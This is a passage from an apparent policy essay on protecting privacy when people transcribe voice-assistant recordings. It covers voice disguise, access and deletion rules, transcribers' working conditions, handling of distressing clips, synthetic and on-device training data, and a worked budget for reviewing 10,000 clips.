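| Rebuilt from a limited set of sound codes | 10.9% | 4.4% | 21.3% |

People made roughly two to four times as many mistakes on disguised words as on the originals. The recogniser's score predicted these mistakes poorly. The system that uses written speech sounds scored as the clearest of the four, but listeners found it the hardest to understand. A recogniser can use the rest of a sentence to guess an unclear word, but the listeners had no sentence to work from. Most researchers still rely on automatic scores. Ménestrel and colleagues cite a review of 110 articles on voice anonymisation,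 of which 72% used a speech recogniser to measure intelligibility and fewer than 4% tested whether people could understand the words.

A transcriber can use the rest of the sentence, so the error rate on whole requests should be lower than the table suggests. Context helps least with names, since a listener can't tell from the rest of "I can't make Dr Pallister's clinic" whether the doctor is called Pallister or Ballister. This matters less if the company has already silenced the names.

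No one seems to have published a test in which people transcribe whole disguised recordings. A company could run one cheaply by giving one group of transcribers 200 original clips and another group the same clips disguised, then counting how often the transcripts differ. Volunteers could supply the recordings, provided these include noise and hesitation. Clean audiobooks would understate the errors, because anonymisation can distort the words in noisy, spontaneous speech.

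### Accents, children and other people in the room

Disguising a voice can also remove what the recogniser was supposed to learn. If a company wants its assistant to work better for speakers with Glaswegian accents, training on clips disguised with a neutral accent won't help. But if the disguise keeps the accent, it leaves a clue to who is speaking.

The company can avoid most of this problem by keeping two copies of each clip. The transcriber hears the disguised copy, and the company pairs the transcript with the original for training, so the recogniser learns from the real accent. But this protects the speaker only from the transcriber. The company still holds the original, so it has personal data to secure and eventually delete. The method also depends on the disguise leaving accented words clear enough to transcribe.

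Disguising voices may also protect some speakers better than others. *Voice Anonymization for All* found that the protection from three systems varied by speakers' sex and dialect, and that the gaps widened against stronger attackers. A company should check the equal error rate (EER) separately for each accent in its recordings.

Voice-disguising software needs adjusting for children. Tushar, Miao and Tong (2026) used recordings of children to adapt one system, which made the disguised speech easier to understand while keeping privacy protection strong. A programme that excludes children's clips will still let a few through, and software built for adults may garble them.

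Most systems are also designed for a single speaker. In Ruth Dunmore's clip, a man talks behind her while a radio plays. Such a system might disguise her voice but garble the man's, or leave his recognisable. The contest's organisers say their methods don't yet apply directly to overlapping speech.

### When to disguise a voice

Disguising voices is most useful when a transcriber might know the speaker. When about a dozen people handled all of Google's Dutch clips, there was a real chance that one of them would hear a relative or a well-known politician. An acquaintance listening by ear is also a weaker attacker than any in the contests, so a moderate disguise that keeps the words clear may be enough. Some products would be useless here because they alter only the features that software uses and deliberately leave the voice sounding the same to people.

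Disguising the voice is also worthwhile when clips leave the company, for instance to go to an outside laboratory. Someone who obtains them could run matching software for as long as they like, so the company should test the disguise against an attacker whose software has been trained on disguised clips. If the recipient doesn't need to correct the words, the text route gives the best protection. The company should also use a new artificial voice for each clip or the same one for all customers. If each customer had a separate artificial voice, anyone could group that customer's clips by ear, just as they could if the clips all carried the same customer code.

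I expect disguising the voice to bring little benefit when a stranger in another country hears an ordinary request once, in a widely spoken language. The extra transcription mistakes could easily outweigh that benefit.

When speakers say their names in a recording, a company gains more by silencing the names first, because a stranger who hears "It's Ruth Dunmore" in an artificial voice still knows who is speaking.

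## Organising the listening, limiting what is kept, and using fewer real recordings

Filters, redaction and voice disguise all miss some clips that identify people. The harm from such a clip depends on what else the transcriber can open, how easily someone can copy the clip, how long the company keeps it, and whether the transcriber has time to be careful. A company can also collect fewer real recordings by relying partly on volunteers, synthetic speech and other substitutes.

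### Access, codes and copies

| Arrangement | Risk it reduces | Risk it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Access limited by task | A transcriber looking up an address or a contact list | Whatever people say in the clip |
| A new random code for each clip | Someone collecting many clips from one speaker | A single clip that identifies its speaker |
| Secure rooms and locked-down devices | Copying, photographs and housemates overhearing | What transcribers remember or write down |
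| Access logs | Searches and downloads that the job doesn't require | Misuse that looks like normal work |
| A built-in spelling aid | Discovering who someone is while checking a name | Names the transcriber already knows |
| Short retention | Leaks of old clips, and better identification tools in future | Anything that happens before deletion |
| Deletion of transcripts and contractors' copies | Copies that outlast a customer's request | Models already trained on the clip |

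Limiting access by task means giving each job its own screen. Someone who corrects words needs the audio and the machine transcript. Someone who checks whether Alexa called the right Laura needs her name but not her phone number. Extra context can help identify a user even after the account name is removed, in text as well as audio. *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026) describes contractors who rate ChatGPT's replies without seeing usernames. However, a summary of what ChatGPT remembers about the user appears above the conversation, and it sometimes indicates where the person may live.

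Giving each clip a new code stops a transcriber from connecting Ruth Dunmore's clip about her kidney clinic with the one about her five a.m. alarm. The company must still be able to find her clips if she withdraws consent, so it can keep the table matching codes to accounts on a separate system that neither transcribers nor their managers can open.

The security firm Sophos reported that a Microsoft contractor listened to clips at home in Beijing. He said the company emailed new contractors the password in plain text. Everyone who joined in the same year had the same password. An access log is of little use when passwords are shared like this, because anyone who guesses a colleague's username can listen under that colleague's name.

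Having managers in an office doesn't make it secure. *Thomas le Bonniec*, a former Siri transcriber's account for the Tech Worker Handbook, describes an office in Cork where two managers were always present. Le Bonniec took 10 or 20 screenshots a day there and found it surprisingly easy. A locked-down device could have blocked the screenshots, but it wouldn't have stopped him from writing down some names and phone numbers, which he had already done. Futurism reported that Amazon workers shared clips in internal chat rooms, sometimes because they found a recording funny and sometimes to relieve stress after a disturbing one. A tool that can't export audio would stop the sharing, but the workers would still need another way to deal with the stress.

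Logs are most useful for detecting actions a transcriber's job never requires, such as searching by customer number or opening clips outside the assigned batch. They can't show that a transcriber recognised a neighbour in an assigned clip.

An offline list of towns, businesses, performers and common surnames could replace the web searches that Google's Dutch-language transcribers made to check spellings. Transcribers would have to guess how to spell rare surnames. A transcriber could still remember "Dunmore" and search for it at home, but she would have to do so deliberately.

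Companies have often kept recordings for much longer than the transcription takes. In 2019 Apple kept Siri recordings for six months, then removed identifying information from a copy that it could keep for two years or more, according to a press report quoted in the blog post *Apple Contractors "Regularly Hear Confidential Details" on Siri Recordings* (2019). A better rule is to delete the audio once somebody has checked the transcript and the training run has finished. The drawback is that the company can't listen again if it later finds that its transcribers misunderstood an instruction.

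Deletion tends to miss copies that people have forgotten about. In its case against Amazon, the FTC cited location data in secondary storage that customers' deletion requests didn't reach. Amazon thought it had fixed the problem in October 2018 and discovered six months later that it hadn't. A company can test its deletion process by recording a nonsense phrase on a test account and letting the clip go through the whole programme. It then requests deletion and searches every system for the phrase, including transcripts, backups and the contractor's machines. The search is easier if the contractor streams clips without storing them.

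### Pay, targets and staff turnover

In 2019 the Spanish newspaper El País compared people who reviewed recordings for Apple and Google through subcontractors. Apple's reviewers had much better conditions for almost identical work, according to the translated extracts in *Apple Contractors “Regularly Hear Confidential Details” on Siri Recordings*. They earned a monthly salary rather than a fee per recording. One worked 30 hours a week for €1,100 a month before tax, with a target of about 150 recordings an hour. That is roughly €8.50 an hour, or about 6 cents a recording at the target rate.

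Tech.co's *Google Pays Contract Workers “A Few Cents” to Transcribe Your Conversations* reports Google's rate in its headline, so Google and Apple may have paid similar amounts per clip. However, a transcriber on piece rates loses money whenever she stops to report a problem. A salary removes that penalty only if she can't be dismissed for missing a target, and Apple's subcontractor could dismiss people for that. One former employee told El País that the target changed several times and was practically impossible to meet by the end.

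At 150 recordings an hour, a transcriber has 24 seconds for each. Le Bonniec's target was 1,300 a day. Another contractor in Cork described more than 1,000 a shift, mostly commands a few seconds long, according to MacRumors' *Apple Contractors Listened to 1,000+ Siri Recordings Per Shift* (2019). ITPro's *Google defends eavesdropping on smart speaker recordings* reported that the man who leaked Google's Dutch clips did only about 1,000 a week, though he didn't say how many hours that took.

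A transcription target that is demanding in one language may be impossible to meet in another. *Cost Analysis of Human-corrected Transcription for Predominately Oral Languages* (2025) measured 36 hours of work for every hour of speech in Bambara, a West African language that people speak far more often than they write. At that rate, a four-second clip takes 144 seconds, so a transcriber could finish 25 an hour rather than 150.

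High turnover means more people hear the recordings. Le Bonniec's employer, GlobeTech, fired people who fell short during the first week of training, some three days after moving from France. His contract was for six months. A firm that replaces a team of 100 every six months lets 200 people a year listen, and it keeps losing those who have learned to handle difficult clips.

Outsourcing also makes it less clear who is responsible. In Cork, an Apple manager trained the staff and watched their behaviour, while a GlobeTech manager enforced the targets and could fire people. *Auditing African Content Moderators' Working Conditions* (2026) argues that confidentiality agreements can help client companies shed responsibility for conditions at their subcontractors. *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (2025) surveyed 63 data workers in Kenya. Of those who had worked for the outsourcing firm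 Sama, 85% reported low pay and 83% reported emotional stress; at Majorel Kenya, both figures were 73%. Many of these workers probably never transcribed speech, so the survey is only indirect evidence about voice assistants.

Transcribers can be given better working conditions. *AfriSwitch* (2026) reports paying bilingual transcribers $10 to $50 an hour, above local market rates, with flexible hours. They worked on public YouTube videos and podcasts rather than private recordings from people's homes.

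Apple moved the listening to its own employees after 2019, and hundreds of contract workers in Ireland lost their jobs. The company can no longer blame a supplier for poor vetting or impossible targets, although employing transcribers directly doesn't make them discreet.

Controls strict enough to stop every leak would also have stopped the transcribers who broke their confidentiality agreements and told the public how these programmes worked. EU law protects workers who report data protection breaches through the proper channels. The contract should state this protection plainly, because Le Bonniec's friends and family told him that Apple could sue him for speaking out.

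### Violence, emergencies and the promise not to identify anyone

One of VRT NWS's sources had to transcribe a recording of a woman who was definitely in distress, and the broadcaster was told there were no clear guidelines for such cases. A Dutch transcriber remembered a long recording in which he thought someone was being physically hurt, according to NL Times' *Google listening in on Dutch conversations*. Two Amazon workers believed they had heard a sexual assault. Amazon said it had procedures for distressing clips, but two employees in Romania who asked for guidance were told it "wasn't Amazon's job to interfere", according to Privacy International's *Hey Alexa, what do Amazon workers know about me?*.

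Le Bonniec reported a clip in which someone described a sexual fantasy about children. His managers had a second person listen to the clip to check his report, then gave him a helpline number. The operator mainly wanted to know whether he was suicidal, but she also asked why he hadn't called the police. He explained that the recording was two to four months old and came from another country, and that only Apple could trace it.

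Tracing a two-month-old recording is too late to get an ambulance to someone who fell, but it may still help if the danger is continuing, as it often is with domestic violence or child abuse. However, a few seconds of screaming may also come from a television, a common cause of accidental recordings, and a mistaken report could frighten a family by sending police to their home.

The law gives transcribers little guidance on what to do when they hear someone who may need help. France and Germany make it a crime not to help a person in danger when one safely could, while England and most US states impose no general duty on strangers. It is doubtful whether the French or German rule covers someone who hears an old recording from an unknown address. The GDPR allows a company to use personal data when necessary to protect someone's life, so data protection law is not a good excuse for doing nothing.

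A duty to help can conflict with what the company has told its customers. The FTC's 2012 test and California's law both call for a public commitment not to re-identify data. A company that has promised never to identify a speaker would break that promise by tracing a woman who is being attacked, and it couldn't trace her at all if it had destroyed the link between the clip and her account. The most honest solution is to announce in advance an exception for serious and continuing danger, and to keep the link for as long as the clip exists. The exception might prevent the company from treating its clips as deidentified under those rules, but this is a small loss because clips that contain names don't qualify anyway.

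Deletion rules cause another conflict, since clips of violence are usually accidental recordings. Google (2019) said that its Assistant immediately deletes audio when it detects an accidental activation, and Apple (2019) said that its team would work to delete such recordings. European regulators expect the same. Before anyone starts listening, a company therefore needs legal advice on how long it may keep a clip while it decides whether someone is in danger.

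The procedure could then work like this:

1. The transcriber stops the recording and presses an alarm button. She doesn't look for the speaker or play the clip to colleagues.
2. A trained responder, on duty whenever transcribers are working, listens once, checks the date and judges whether the danger seems real and continuing.
3. If it does, another authorised person opens the link to the account and gives the emergency services the location and a description of what the recording contains. Nobody contacts the account holder, who may be the attacker.
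4. If it doesn't, the responder deletes the clip and records the decision without describing the speaker.
5. The transcriber gets a paid break and access to a counsellor from her first day, and the time doesn't count against her target.

This procedure still makes a second person listen to something terrible, which appalled Le Bonniec, but a trained responder who has chosen the work is better than a randomly chosen colleague. It also can't turn transcription into an emergency service. Catching a heart attack in time would require software to monitor every home as people speak, which is far more intrusive than reviewing a sample.

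### Substitutes for customers' recordings

| Substitute | Privacy | Cost | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid volunteers reading aloud | Strong, because the company chooses the words | A few cents a sentence in some countries | Good for names and accents, poor for hesitation and noise |
| Paid volunteers speaking freely | Weaker, because other people may talk too | Higher, because someone must also transcribe the speech | Closest to real use |
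| Synthetic speech | Strong, if the scripts are invented | Low once the system works | Much better with some real speech added |
| Training on the device | The audio stays with the customer | Engineering, and computing on customers' devices | Close to central training if correct transcripts exist |
| Transcripts written by AI models | Nobody listens, but the company still holds the audio | Lowest | Worst on the words that recognisers already miss |

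For *NaijaS2ST* (2026), a collection for speech translation research, more than 250 people in Nigeria each recorded about 250 sentences for $15, or about 6 cents a sentence. The sentences came from public text collections, so nobody had to say anything private. A voice-assistant company could write sentences with many invented names and ask people with different accents to read them, to replace some of what redaction removes from customers' recordings.

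Unscripted speech is harder to collect fairly, because the device also records the volunteer's family and friends, as the smartwatch experiment showed. Everyone in the household has to agree, and visitors need to know that they may be recorded.

#### Synthetic speech

Synthetic speech has improved quickly, but the results depend on how the company uses it. In *Enhancing Speech Recognition through Text-to-Speech and Voice Conversion Augmentation* (2026), a recogniser trained on 20 hours of synthetic speech was useless, with a word error rate of 97.1%, compared with 34.4% for one trained on 20 hours of real speech.

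In *When Synthetic Speech Is All You Have*, Kumar, Labrak and colleagues (2026) did much better with phone calls to banks. They began with a recogniser trained on audiobooks, which got 66.4% of the words in the calls wrong. Ordinary training on 54 hours of synthetic calls reduced this to 36.7%. They then added a method in which the recogniser produces several transcripts of each recording and learns to favour those with fewer errors. This cut the error rate to 20.2%, still more than twice the 9.5% they reached with real calls.

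Adding a little real speech helped a great deal. The researchers kept the 54 synthetic hours, used only the second training method and varied the amount of real speech:

| Hours of real calls added | 0 | 1 | 5 | 10 | 25 | 54 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word error rate | 22.1% | 20.3% | 15.5% | 14.0% | 13.0% | 12.6% |

The first ten hours produced 85% of the improvement from all 54 hours. If a typical assistant clip lasts four seconds, ten hours is 9,000 clips, far fewer than the companies were reviewing in 2019.

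Labrak, Sanchez-Cortes and colleagues (2026), in *How to Leverage Synthetic Speech for LLM-Based ASR Systems?*, combined synthetic speech with a quarter of the real calls, about 13.6 hours, and matched the accuracy of training on all the real calls. They added the echoes of real rooms to the synthetic speech, which made it sound much less natural but more like the untidy recordings the recogniser had to handle. They also changed how the recogniser combines information from its internal layers.

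In both experiments, the synthetic voices read out transcripts that people had written from real calls. The method therefore reduced the amount of real audio used for training, but people had still listened to all the calls. To protect its customers, a company would have to use invented scripts, which may be less like what customers say.

#### Training on the device and transcripts from AI models

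In on-device training, also called federated learning, each phone or smart speaker trains a copy of the recogniser on its own recordings. It sends the adjusted numbers, not the audio, to a central server, which averages them. Ali, Falavigna and Brutti (2026), in *SpeechLLM Meets Federated Learning for End-to-End ASR*, simulated this by treating each of 251 audiobook readers as a separate device. The word error rate was 6.4%, compared with 6.1% when they trained on all the speech in one place. In Italian the rates were about 22% and 20.1%.

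Those readers' recordings came with correct transcripts, which a smart speaker doesn't have. If Alexa transcribes "Austin" as "Boston", training on the device will reinforce the mistake unless the customer corrects it. Customers sometimes repeat or rephrase a failed request, and a device could learn from that, but on-device training doesn't remove the need for reference transcripts.

AI transcripts have a similar weakness, because recognisers tend to miss the same rare words. Agreement between models is therefore weak evidence that an unusual name is right. But most current systems do well on clear English, so a company has little reason to pay anyone to transcribe an ordinary timer request. AI models are more useful for sorting clips, since they can handle the easy ones and send a clip to a person when their transcripts differ.

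#### Where people still need to listen

The strongest case for human transcripts of real household speech is in testing, because synthetic tests can badly mislead a company. In *Zero-Shot Voice Cloning for Synthetic Data Augmentation in Children's ASR* (2026), one recogniser had a word error rate of 2.1% on synthetic children's speech and 16.4% on real children's speech. Adding real speech to the training cut the error rate on real speech almost in half, to 9.2%, but the synthetic rate fell only to 1.9%, so someone who saw only the synthetic scores would have thought the extra recordings barely helped. Synthetic tests can also raise false alarms. *Synthetic Twins* (2026) cites a finding that 21% to 34% of the failures found in synthetic tests don't occur with human speech.

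None of these experiments tested speech from across a noisy kitchen, where assistants struggle and substitutes are probably least realistic. A company still needs people to transcribe some of that speech, but reusing a small test set would expose far fewer customers than a constant supply of new clips.

### A decision for 10,000 clips

Suppose a company has 10,000 clips from households where every adult has opted in, and limits how many come from each home. It sorts the clips with software before anyone listens. Most of the numbers below are assumptions, which the company would replace with its own measurements.

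| What the software finds | Clips | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| The recording seems accidental | 1,045 | Delete unheard |
| A child or a second voice | 1,155 | Delete unheard |
| Words about illness, sex, religion or crime | 300 | Delete unheard |
| An easy request that two recognisers transcribe identically | 5,300 | Delete unheard |
| A difficult request, or one of 200 easy ones chosen at random | 2,200 | Redact, then let a transcriber listen |

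The first row assumes that 1% of the clips, or 100, are accidental and that the filter catches 55 of them, the rate in Samsung's test. The filter also rejects 10% of genuine requests, or 990. Up to 45 accidental clips remain, and the later filters should catch some of them. The 200 easy clips are there to reveal mistakes that both recognisers make.

Ruth Dunmore's clip should fail the second test because a man is talking behind her. If the software misses him, the clip should fail the third test because it contains the word "kidney". If the recogniser also gets that word wrong, redaction might still silence some of the names.

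Difficult clips probably contain more names than average, so suppose that 220 of the 2,200 include one spoken identifier each. At the redaction rates estimated for hard clips, between 66 and 121 of these would still be audible. The company therefore can't call the set anonymous, and all its rules on access and deletion still matter. The company disguises the voices only if the transcribers come from a small language community.

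The transcribers are salaried employees. They have a minute for each clip, so the whole job takes about 37 hours. Even at $50 an hour, the top rate that *AfriSwitch* paid, this costs around $1,800. At Apple's old pace of 24 seconds a clip, the job would take 15 hours and cost about $1,100 less. That saving doesn't justify leaving transcribers no time to press the button that deletes an accidental recording.

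Each type of data has its own deletion date:

- The 7,800 unheard clips and their machine transcripts go within a day.
- The unedited originals of the other 2,200 go once somebody has checked the edited clips and transcripts, and after 30 days at the latest.
- The edited clips and transcripts go after a year, or earlier if the customer asks. The company sets aside 500 of them for testing and replaces these each year.
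- The table that links codes to accounts loses each entry when the company deletes the last copy of that clip.

The 2,200 clips contain about two and a half hours of speech. The bank experiment suggests that this is enough to help but too little to get most of the benefit. The company can process another batch and stop when new batches no longer reduce errors on the test set. To cover the names that redaction removed, it can pay volunteers to read 5,000 invented requests, which would cost $300 at the Nigerian rate and more in richer countries.
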